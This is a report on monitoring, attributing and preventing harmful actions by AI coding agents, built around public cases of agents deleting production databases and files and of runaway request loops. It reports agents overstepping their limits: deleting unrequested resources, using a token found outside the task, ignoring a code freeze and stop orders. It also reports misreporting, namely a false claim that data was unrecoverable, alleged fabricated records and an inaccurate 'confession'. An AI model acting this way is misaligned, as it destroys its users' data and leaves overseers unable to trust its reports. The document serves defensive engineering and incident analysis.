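# Monitoring gaps in autonomous agents: destructive actions, request flooding and what companies can see

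## How an agent acts inside a company and where its actions can be recorded

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. Companies use agents to write and release software, maintain databases, answer customers and run cloud services, so they give the agents logins and keys to real systems. Some agents have done serious damage with that access. One deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. Others have sent so many calls to a service that it slowed, failed or ran up a large bill. This is called request flooding, whether or not anyone intended it.

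A destructive action, such as deleting a database, is one that deletes, overwrites or disables something and is hard or impossible to reverse. An attacker can cause one by planting instructions in text that an agent reads, and much of the security literature deals with attackers. But an agent can also cause this harm when nobody is manipulating it, which is called a non-adversarial incident. The company needs to detect both kinds. A monitoring gap is a failure to record an action, attribute it, notice it, or notice it in time.

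### From an instruction to a deletion

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot delete anything on its own. The software around it, called the harness, passes the model its context, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. In Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes this distinction from the product's documentation.

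The same model behaves differently depending on how a company sets up the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a preliminary finding by OpenAI that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could be more than a hundred times lower under a production harness and system prompt than in a research set-up. OpenAI measured this itself, on a single evaluation, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other settings. The finding is still a good reason to record the harness as well as the model when logging an agent's actions.

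Suppose Mara, an engineer at an online furniture shop, types "clear out the old staging storage" into a coding agent on her laptop at 16:02 on a Thursday. Staging is a copy of the company's systems used to try out changes before release. She means one bucket (a named container for files at a cloud provider) full of test files from 2023.

The user's request is a small part of what reaches the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex assembles the prompt, the full text sent to the model. The prompt includes standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the file and network limits, rules on when to ask permission, the current folder and finally the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is one request to act, such as a shell command, a database query or a call to a web service.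 The harness, the software around the model, runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. Bolin notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of calls.

Mara's agent first runs a command to list the company's storage buckets. The command needs a credential to prove that the caller has access, and the cloud provider's command-line program finds a key in a settings file on her laptop. The key belongs to "deploy-bot", a service account, which is a login for a program rather than a person. The company's release script and nightly backup use the same account.

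Three buckets have "staging" in their names. The model writes a short script to delete them, and the harness runs it without asking because Mara has allowed scripts in her project folder. The storage service, which is the target system here, receives three requests with a valid key and makes two checks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes whose credential has arrived, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows this particular action. The key belongs to deploy-bot, which is allowed to delete buckets, so the service deletes all three.

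At 16:04 the agent reports that it has cleared the old staging storage. One of the three buckets it deleted was labelled as staging but held the product photographs for the live shop. Deleting it was an overeager action, meaning that the agent went beyond what the user asked for while pursuing a harmless task.

### Where a record can arise

The harness transcript, the file where the harness stores the conversation and tool calls, is usually the fullest record of what an agent did. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe Uber's monitoring system, which they built around these files. Their program reads the data that three coding agents store locally and links the user's prompt, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and the results.

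These files stay on the user's machine, though. Claude Code saves everything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output, in a plain-text transcript, which it deletes after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic. A company that wants the records in one central place has to set up the export. Claude Code can export counters, event records and traces, which link all the steps in one agent task through a common identifier. Tracing is off by default, and even after an administrator turns it on, the exported steps omit the text of prompts and the details of tool calls until further settings add them. Cowork, a sister product for general office work, exports only metadata by default, according to Anthropic. There is a reason for this caution, since the omitted text can contain passwords and customer data, but an investigator using the central record can see only that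 a command ran, not what the command was.

Transcripts also miss activity below the level of the tool call. The harness logs that it ran a script, but the script can start other programs, and *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can escape tool-call logging. Anyone relying on a transcript also has to trust the harness that wrote it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which a separate component signs and records every call that uses a credential. It labels local file edits "runtime-reported" because the only account of them comes from the agent's own harness. The agent's closing message is even weaker evidence, and *What makes a harness a harness* recommends using ordinary code to check such claims against the real state of the system.

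Actions can also be recorded at the endpoint, the laptop or server on which the agent runs. Security software there logs processes, file writes and network connections, whichever program causes them, so it can record the actions that Mara's script caused. These logs don't show why an action happened. In an example from Li and colleagues, the endpoint record contains a file write but neither the prompt behind it nor the tools that led up to it. The logs can also be long. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent that fetched and built a small software project produced 521 events, which their program merged into 37. Zheng and colleagues also capture the agent's traffic with the model and match it to the system events by parent process, timing, and shared file names or commands. Three case studies show that this matching can work, but they don't measure how often it fails.

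Endpoint records can also help find agents that nobody registered. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reads what Windows already stores about processes, connections and files, and combines signals that would each be ambiguous alone. Its targets include short scripts that call a model directly. But an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud leaves no endpoint records because it doesn't run on a company endpoint.

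The identity provider is the service that staff use to sign in and programs use to get temporary tokens. Its log records sign-ins and when tokens are issued, but not what the holder does afterward. When an agent uses a key from a settings file, as Mara's did, the log may contain nothing about the task.

A network proxy relays traffic between the company and the outside. It can log destinations, times and volumes, and also content if the company has set it up to decrypt traffic. Some companies place a more specialised gateway between the agent and its model or tools, where it can capture tool calls. Li and colleagues decided against a gateway for Uber because it would have required changes to the agent software, did not work with streamed responses, and left out context that exists only on the machine. They were comparing a rival with their own design, which may have biased their assessment,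 but a gateway does miss that context because it handles only the traffic that passes through it.

Applications keep their own logs, which record what their developers expected to need. For example, most programmers store successive versions of their code in Git. Its history shows who committed a change, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that it does not show which model an agent used or which tools the agent called.

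The remaining record is the cloud audit log, which lets others establish later who did what, when and with what authority. It typically lists each administrative request with the account, time, source address and resource. Because the cloud provider writes it, rather than the harness, it is the best evidence that a deletion happened. However, it may not identify which agent acted. Surapani and colleagues warn that when agents share credentials, downstream systems may receive only a generic key.

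With common settings, Mara's company would find roughly this on Thursday evening:

| Place | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness transcript | Mara's sentence, the list of buckets, the script and its output | Independent proof of what the storage service did |
| Endpoint record | The script file, the processes it started, connections to the cloud provider | Mara's request and the model's reasoning |
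| Identity provider | Mara's sign-in that morning | Any sign of the deletion |
| Network proxy | Times and sizes of encrypted connections | The names of the buckets |
| Application log | Missing-image errors from the shop after 16:04 | The cause of the errors |
| Cloud audit log | Three deletions by deploy-bot, with times and source address | Mara, the agent and the task |

### Four questions to ask of any incident

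*Was the action recorded?* Yes, the cloud audit log alone would show that the buckets were deleted at 16:04. If the agent had only read the photographs, that might well not have been recorded, since many systems log reads less fully than deletions.

Tying the record to the agent and to the person behind it takes work, because the audit log names deploy-bot, which the release script and the backup also use. An investigator could match the source address to Mara's laptop and the time to her transcript if they look within 30 days. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for cases where authenticated calls cannot be traced to a task that a human authorized. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credential, because it passes every formal check.

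Nobody noticed the deletion that day. Deploy-bot was allowed to delete buckets, so no alarm went off. Stored copies of the photographs kept the shop looking normal over the weekend, while errors piled up in a log that nobody was reading. The first complaint reached Mara's team on Monday at nine.

*Was it in time to stop or undo the harm?* The company had decent records but learned of the deletion too late to recover the photographs. Detection time, the time from a harmful action to the moment someone responsible learns of it, was about 89 hours, and the cloud provider in this story keeps deleted buckets for only 72 hours.

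A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. People can also notice harm that no system recorded, such as a website going offline, but they then mostly have to guess which agent caused it and on whose behalf. A later section covers what a log needs to contain so that they don't have to guess.

### Monitoring, prevention and recovery

Monitoring shows people what an agent did, prevention stops an action before it takes effect, and recovery repairs the damage afterwards. A company can be good at one of these and bad at the others. A separate backup would have been enough to restore the photographs, but without a log, nobody would have known what to change before the next clear-out.

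One preventive control is an approval gate, a check by a person or a program that an action must pass before it runs. Permission rules set which actions need approval. A sandbox is a technical boundary around the files, networks and processes that the agent can reach. Gertler and colleagues list sandbox and permissions separately because one can fail when the other doesn't. For example, a process can stay inside its sandbox and still destroy what the sandbox contains. Mara's case was similar, since her sandbox let her agent's traffic through to the cloud provider and her permission rules let the script run.

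The sandbox may also cover less than users expect. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Third-party tools, which connect through an interface called the Model Context Protocol, have to enforce their own limits.

Monitoring can prevent harm if it is fast enough. Uber's program collects transcripts once an hour, which suits an investigation but would have been too slow to stop a deletion two minutes after the request. Li and colleagues therefore added checks inside the harness that block some credential leaks as they happen. Recording is still useful when it can't prevent harm. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, cites a classic principle of computer security that a system which cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

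### Why agents strain controls built for people and programs

Companies have used logins, audit logs and permission rules for decades, and none of the papers here argues for abandoning them. But these controls depend on assumptions about whoever is acting, and those assumptions can fail when an autonomous agent is acting.

A company can work out in advance, from a fixed program's source code, which calls to expect and raise an alarm at any others, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. Zheng and colleagues note that a rule that watches for only one command fails as soon as the agent gets the same result with another. Tallam argues that existing permission systems judge one request at a time, while an agent can combine permitted requests into something nobody authorized, such as reading a confidential file and later sending a message outside the company. Tallam infers this from how the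 systems work and gives no failure rate, because the tests covered the core of a design that would extend those systems, not live agents under existing controls.

Agents can also act too fast for people to intervene. Mara could have stopped the deletion only by reading the script before it ran, and her settings did not give her the chance. Uber's monitoring system handles more than 10,000 agent sessions a day from over 7,200 machines. People cannot read that many transcripts, so Li and colleagues use a language model to screen the events first and pass on the suspicious ones for closer analysis.

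Mara's company might replace the shared key with delegated access, in which an agent acts with the rights of a particular user. The agent's actions would then appear in the audit log under Mara's name, which is an improvement, but they would look the same as her own commands. The agent would also have all the rights her token carries. Surapani and colleagues explain that ordinary tokens specify types of access, such as reading files or sending email, but not the task for which the user lent the token.

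Shared agents make it even harder to tell who requested an action. Staff can call on Claude Tag in a common chat channel, where it works under an identity that belongs to the whole organization, and Anthropic tells administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify who made the request. Identifying the requester is harder again when a person instructs one agent, which instructs a second, which calls a tool. According to Tallam, existing authorization systems reduce such a chain to a single member, typically the most recent caller, and lose track of the person who made the request.

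## Case reports of agents that deleted data

Between July 2025 and September 2026, five deletions by coding agents became public in enough detail for outsiders to reconstruct them. No attacker appears in any of the accounts, so all five count as non-adversarial. Nearly all the information comes from people who lost data, companies that sell the tools, or employees who spoke anonymously, and most of these sources have an interest in who is blamed.

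### PocketOS: a key made for something else

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company kept its database with Railway, a cloud host. On the afternoon of Friday, 24 April 2026, it was using the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, for a routine task in its staging environment. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

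Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage, which nobody had asked it to do. The agent found a token, a string of characters that works as a key, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send one deletion command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions. The volume turned out to hold the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so both were gone nine seconds later.

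Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he did not know that it also gave full control of the account. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes that although narrower tokens existed, the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

Published reports disagree about the date of the deletion and the length of the outage. Crane wrote on a Saturday that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which puts it on Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, gives the same date on its *Railway API* page. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated Monday 27 April, probably because the OECD's incident monitor picked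 up the news then. The OECD entry and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both give a 30-hour outage, but Crane used that figure for how long he had been waiting, when he posted, for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from a three-month-old backup.

The "significant data loss" in the OECD entry was real but temporary. On that Saturday, PocketOS was missing three months of bookings and sign-ups, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild them from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered the database and that PocketOS had all its data back. Tom's Hardware and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also report a recovery, but only Railway says it was complete.

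The deletion was well recorded, and Crane could publish the exact command. It was easier for him than for Railway to tie the command to the agent. Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the call like one from any release script, so Railway could probably have traced it only as far as the token from its own log. Within ten minutes, Crane was writing to Railway's chief executive on X. But the deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to step in, so the outcome depended entirely on whether someone could undo it.

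### Replit and SaaStr: a freeze that nothing enforced

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service that hosts an app, its database and the agent that writes the code. According to an article copied in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he spent nine days working with the agent on a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code, and when he came back the agent had erased the database. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

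Fortune describes the freeze as a protective measure, but it seems to have been only an instruction to the agent that no software enforced. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this should never be possible. That weekend, Replit began rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases.

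When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent answered that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. He then reported, in a post quoted by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. Replit had already promised in its quick-start documentation that a rollback would reverse database changes, as The Stack pointed out. The AI Incident Database, which holds a copy of The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), still lists the case as a loss of production data, although Lemkin got his data back.

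Attribution was simple here because one person and one agent were building the app. Lemkin found the damage when he returned to the project, but the reports give no detection time. He also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data (SFist, 2025). If he is right, that is a separate monitoring problem, because invented records can make a damaged database look healthy on a quick check.

### DataTalks.Club: the missing file came back

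*How I Dropped Our Production Database* is the most detailed of the five accounts, an hour-by-hour timeline that Alexey Grigorev published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose course platform stored 2.5 years of homework, projects and rankings on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed the servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to written descriptions. Terraform records what it has built in a state file and treats anything missing from that file as nonexistent. The command `terraform destroy` removes everything listed in the file.

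On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was adding a second website to the same set-up. His agent, Claude Code, had advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform started to build everything again. Grigorev noticed that the list of new resources was implausibly long, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.

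While it did so, Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder from the other computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which he did not notice. It then wrote that deleting the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner than removing them one by one. He found this logical and let it run `terraform destroy`. The old state file listed the production system, so Terraform removed the database, the network and the servers.

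Fortune (2026) traces the disaster to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicates. The deletion happened because the missing state file was restored. With only the new state file, the same command would have removed roughly what Grigorev wanted to remove. The introduction to Rootly's later interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions, which fits his timeline better.

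Grigorev was watching this agent and read its proposal before approving it, but he did not know which state file was in use, so his approval offered little protection. Soon after the command finished, he checked the course platform and found it down. AWS support confirmed that the request had told AWS to delete the database and all its snapshots, which are stored copies of the database at a given moment. The agent presumably ran with Grigorev's own access, so AWS had no obvious way to tell its requests from his.

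After an AI coding assistant deleted his website's data, Grigorev lost about a day of service, not the 2.5 years of data reported in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). He paid for a higher tier of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot that he could not see in his own console. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table in the recovered database held 1,943,200 rows.

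### The 48,218 files: no copy elsewhere

This case has the weakest evidence because it rests on one developer's Reddit post from September 2026, which is no longer online and which nobody appears to have verified. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-option prices. Ten went well, and the eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing repairs without touching the live files.

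The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to folders elsewhere on the computer. These pointed to the live work. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* adds that the existing build script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear it. The script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them from the live work.

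The agent's script had a safeguard, but two reports describe it as incomplete. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the script avoided symbolic links but not Windows junctions, which are a similar but distinct kind of pointer. TechRadar reports instead that the script protected the junction folders themselves but not the folders nested below them. A test on a handful of files might have exposed the problem.

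The agent noticed the deletion and told the developer at once: "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." It was also clear which agent had deleted the files. But the deletion destroyed part of the evidence. The project's Git history sat in the same folder tree, and the script deleted its stored contents and its logs. Git could still list 7,221 file names but could not restore the files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a Git repository on the same disk is no independent backup. The developer admitted that he had not been using GitHub properly. Doing so would have given him a copy on another company's servers. Reddit users suggested file-recovery software, but none of the reports mentions a successful recovery.

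### Kiro: Amazon disputes the cause

In December 2025 AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in one region in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter, cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

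Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the failure to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. These statements are compatible with the newspaper's story. Amazon called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and its rebuttal does not address the report that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment.

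The two sides also disagreed about a second outage. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is about which part of the company it affected. The Standard dates both outages to December, but the Financial Times gave that month only for the Cost Explorer failure.

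Amazon had enough of a record to write an internal postmortem, which it has not released. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, so the logs may well show the engineer's role but not whether the engineer or the tool chose the action. None of the accounts explains how Amazon noticed the problem. Amazon says that no customer enquired about it. No one reports lost data, so this was an outage caused by a deletion, and rebuilding the environment ended it. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports a mandatory Amazon meeting in March 2026 about several other outages, one of them related to AI-assisted coding.

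### What an agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent gave a contrite answer that listed the principles it had violated. Among other things, it said it had guessed instead of verifying and had run a destructive command without being asked. Crane published the answer as a written confession, and it became the best-known part of the story.

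As with everything else the agent wrote, the harness added Crane's question to the conversation and the model generated a plausible continuation. Given the transcript, the rules and a question from a user whose database had just been deleted, an apology listing broken rules was a likely reply whether or not those rules had anything to do with the deletion. Nothing in the process compares the explanation with the computation that produced the command. The Verge recommended taking such details "with a grain of salt" because some of them came from the chatbot itself.

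One part of the PocketOS confession also doesn't match the event. The safety rule it quotes forbids destructive *Git* commands, such as overwriting shared code history, but the agent deleted a volume through Railway's API, which has nothing to do with Git. Extending the rule to cover that deletion is sensible, but the agent did so only afterward, and a reader who relies on the confession would conclude that Crane had given it a rule against what it did. Anyone with the transcript can check whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the command, but no record can confirm that it "guessed" the volume belonged only to staging.

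Lemkin's agent also produced a confession, calling the deletion a catastrophic error in judgment, according to Tom's Hardware. Its false statement that the database could not be recovered mattered more. A mistaken account of an agent's motives wastes an investigator's time, but someone who believed this statement might have given up on a database that a rollback could restore, making the loss permanent.

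Agents can still help to find a cause when they work from records. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis after Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Claude read the log and identified the deletion command, which ended in `~/`, the shorthand for the user's entire home folder. Anyone can confirm the diagnosis by reading that line. An investigator can check an agent's explanation against the records and disregard the parts that no record could confirm.

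### Who was to blame

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He argued that he had paid for a top model and given it explicit safety rules, and that Cursor advertised guardrails against this kind of damage. He also listed earlier failures, including one from December 2025 in which an agent carried on after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in that case. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user blamed Crane for leaving a production key in a random file. In the case of the 48,218 files, Reddit commenters said the developer should have kept backups. Grigorev accepted the blame for his own data loss.

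There is good reason to blame the models. At PocketOS and SaaStr, the agent deleted data although nobody had asked for any deletion. Grigorev and the Reddit developer did want something deleted, but the agent removed far more than they intended. Written instructions gave little protection to Lemkin, who had declared a freeze, or to Crane, who had written rules. According to TechRadar, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to stop while it was deleting and archiving hundreds of her emails, but it continued. Crane's own case supports his conclusion that such instructions are advisory and that the systems the agent calls have to enforce them.

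Missing backups largely explain how much damage the deletions did, though not why any of them happened. Crane's case on this point is weaker than his post suggests, because Railway's documentation, which he quotes, said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and his most recent recoverable copy was three months old. He is right, though, that a copy in the same volume is hardly a backup.

Crane's complaint that Railway's API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation also has merit, because a single mistaken call was enough to lose everything. A simple confirmation prompt might not have helped, because an agent that can send a deletion command can usually also type "DELETE" when asked. Crane therefore asks for confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message or email.

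Amazon is right that an engineer with the same excessive permissions could have deleted the same environment by hand, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have. Amazon, which sells Kiro, told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it published no figures. It later made peer review mandatory for production access. According to the Financial Times, a second person's approval was already the normal practice, and the engineers had skipped it.

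These explanations are compatible. In the best-documented cases, the agent made a mistake, its access let the mistake reach live data, and the way the owner or host kept backups determined how long the damage lasted. A company using an agent can do little about the model's error rate, but it and its host control access and backups. Railway and Replit both changed their products in these areas.

### Reversible deletion, narrow tokens and separate backups

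When PocketOS lost its database, Railway already let customers undo a volume deletion within 48 hours if they had made it in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. Deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway knew about the difference. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

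Railway fixed this by giving the API the same delay. After a deletion request, the data now stays in place for 48 hours so that someone can cancel. Railway also delays deleting the backups. An earlier post by Abdelwahab, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes Temporal, the workflow engine that handles the delay. Temporal tracks long-running processes and can pause one for two days before the final step.

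With this in place, Crane could have had his database back within minutes. But the delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, and Mara's company, in the previous section's example, took longer than that. The delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume. If an agent empties the tables inside a database, the volume remains, and Railway's undo button would not bring the rows back.

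Narrow tokens would have worked earlier, by making the deletion call fail. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, while Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, which a user can narrow further to one environment. Both have a point, because these tokens limit where they can be used, while Crane wanted to limit what they could do. A project token that could change the domains of his production services might still have been able to delete the production volume, but a token limited to domain changes could not have. Abdelwahab also mentions finer permissions for outside apps that act on a user's behalf, but Crane's token was not of that kind.

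A backup is separate if the command that deletes the original cannot also delete it. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both had recent backups that were deleted along with the database. Both recovered their data because the host held a copy that the customer could not see. Abdelwahab mentions offsite "disaster backups" that Railway keeps for every customer, but he doesn't explicitly say that PocketOS's data came from them. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform does not manage. He had never fully tested a restore before he needed one, so a program now restores the latest backup into a fresh database every night and runs a query to check whether it works.

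The table lists what each control would probably have changed. The entries are inferences from the accounts above, since nobody has rerun the incidents.

| Case | Reversible deletion | Narrow access | Separate backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Crane cancels the deletion himself | The call fails if the token covers only domains | Recent bookings return without Railway's help |
| Replit and SaaStr | Already available as rollback | An agent limited to development cannot reach live data | Insurance if the rollback had failed |
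| DataTalks.Club | Grigorev cancels the deletion that night | Terraform fails to delete the database | Restoration starts at once, without AWS support |
| 48,218 files | Files come back if the script only moves them to a holding folder | The script stops at the edge of the test folder, if the sandbox recognises junctions | Everything uploaded to GitHub survives |
| Kiro | Possibly a shorter outage | The change fails, on Amazon's own account of the cause | Little difference, since nobody reports lost data |

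Replit's current documentation page, *Data recovery*, describes checkpoints for the development database and point-in-time restoration for production, with seven days of history on one of its paid plans. Lemkin has kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements".

### What five cases can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm is possible. The PocketOS case shows that a token created for a harmless purpose can still be dangerous. Other companies can use its details to decide what to check, such as whether their tokens can delete production data and whether their backups would survive the deletion.

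Case reports cannot show how often agents delete data in this way. Nobody has counted the sessions in which an agent with similar access worked without trouble, and the number of harmful sessions is just as uncertain. Four of these cases became known because the person who lost data wrote about it publicly, and the fifth because employees talked to a newspaper. A company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to publicize the loss. The press coverage adds less evidence than it seems to, because most articles about PocketOS are based on Crane's single post.

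The selection of cases also makes detection look easier than it is. In most of these stories, the damage came to light within minutes because a website went down or the agent reported it. If an agent deletes records that the company consults once a year, no website goes down, and the loss can go unnoticed and unreported. Collections of incidents, which a later section examines, also tend to miss such losses because they draw on the same kind of report.

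## Case reports of request flooding and runaway loops

A single call deleted the PocketOS database. In a flood, by contrast, each request may be harmless and permitted, and the damage comes from the total number of requests. Checking a delivery once is part of an agent's job, but checking it every second all weekend can slow the service or run up a large bill. A permission rule that applies to one request at a time would allow both.

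The evidence here is weaker than for deletions. Most of the reported cases are about money, and many come from anonymous posts or from companies that sell cost controls.

### How harmless requests add up

If a task has no clear end, the model may never produce the final message that stops the agent's loop. AI Productivity describes a coding agent that spent a night monitoring pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The owner had set no iteration limit or spending cap, and the bill was about $6,000.

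TinyFish points out that such loops used to stop by accident, when the agent filled its context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once) and the resulting error ended the run. Some windows now hold more than a million tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and charge for text, so a loop can run longer before it causes that error. One setting in Cursor also raises the limit on tool calls from 25 to 200.

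Retries can also cause floods. Programs routinely repeat failed requests because many failures are brief, but the repeats multiply when several layers of software do this. Suppose an agent at Mara's furniture shop looks up the stock of a chair while the stock database is down. The agent tries up to four times. Each attempt goes to a gateway that also tries up to four times, and each gateway attempt reaches an inventory service that queries the database up to four times. One lookup becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries when the database is least able to handle them. If a hundred agents do the same, the database receives 6,400 queries.

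Agents can also check too often on work that is already under way. Avaya's *The Customer Agent Stampede* describes a hypothetical in which 10,000 personal agents each check on a delivery six times in an hour, sending the company 60,000 requests about 10,000 deliveries. Avaya, which sells customer-service software, offers this as a planning example and has no evidence of how often such surges happen.

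When an agent splits its task among sub-agents, they send requests at the same time. Microsoft estimates the number of model calls in a task by multiplying the sequential steps by the parallel sub-agents, so 20 sub-agents taking 30 steps each make 600 calls. Sub-agents may also call the same tool at once. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises an account by the start-up GetOnStack, in which 1,000 agents called a single tool server. A response that took half a second on a developer's machine took 47 seconds in production.

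Finally, two agents can get stuck in a loop with each other. One asks for clarification, the other replies with a question, and each treats the other's message as new work. Unless some rule determines when the task is finished, they can continue until someone stops them or the money runs out.

### Why long loops are so expensive

Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* points out that the harness resends the whole conversation with every call to the model, so by step 20 the user has paid for the same history 20 times.

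If the context starts at *c* tokens and grows by *d* tokens each turn, then *n* turns send this many input tokens in total:

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term is the opening context, sent *n* times. The second is the accumulated history, which grows with the square of the number of turns. The table uses a context that starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per turn, and a price of $3 per million input tokens, which Anhaia lists for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*.

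| Turns | Input tokens sent | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 million | $1.74 | $0.30 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $125.40 | $13.64 |

Without caching, ten times as many turns cost 72 times as much. With caching, the provider keeps a processed copy of the start of the prompt and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. The last column is based on cached text at a tenth of the normal price, with no extra charge for storage. Caching then saves almost 90% on the longer run, but ten times as many turns still cost 45 times as much. The saving disappears if the start of the prompt changes or the stored copy expires between calls. Caching also doesn't reduce the load on an overloaded service, because the agent sends just as many requests.

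Based on the same figures, if the context window that accidentally limited this loop had held 200,000 tokens, the loop would have failed at about turn 97, after sending some 10 million tokens.

### Where the $47,000 bills come from

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), an article written for the data-security company Cyera from a collection of reported incidents, lists three separate loops that each cost $47,000. The first was in a research pipeline built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents. The second was in a "multi-agent system", and the third was a data-enrichment loop that made 2.3 million calls in one weekend. The article gives no source for any of them.

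The first two cases are probably the same story. Anhaia traces the LangChain case to a post on Medium, which the website Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the post's author as Teja Kusireddy, an engineer. In this story, four agents were doing research, and two of them exchanged requests for clarification for 11 days. ZenML's summary of the GetOnStack account has the same four agents, the same 11 days and the same weekly costs to the dollar. Okodi's later retelling, *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, calls it a "multi-agent research system" with LangChain-style agents, which fits two of Cyera's three entries.

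The weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 total $25,658, little more than half of the $47,000 headline figure. More charges may have arrived after the fourth week, but neither Anhaia nor ZenML explains the difference. GetOnStack was also promoting a product meant to prevent such loops, and ZenML warns that nobody has independently verified the product's claimed capabilities.

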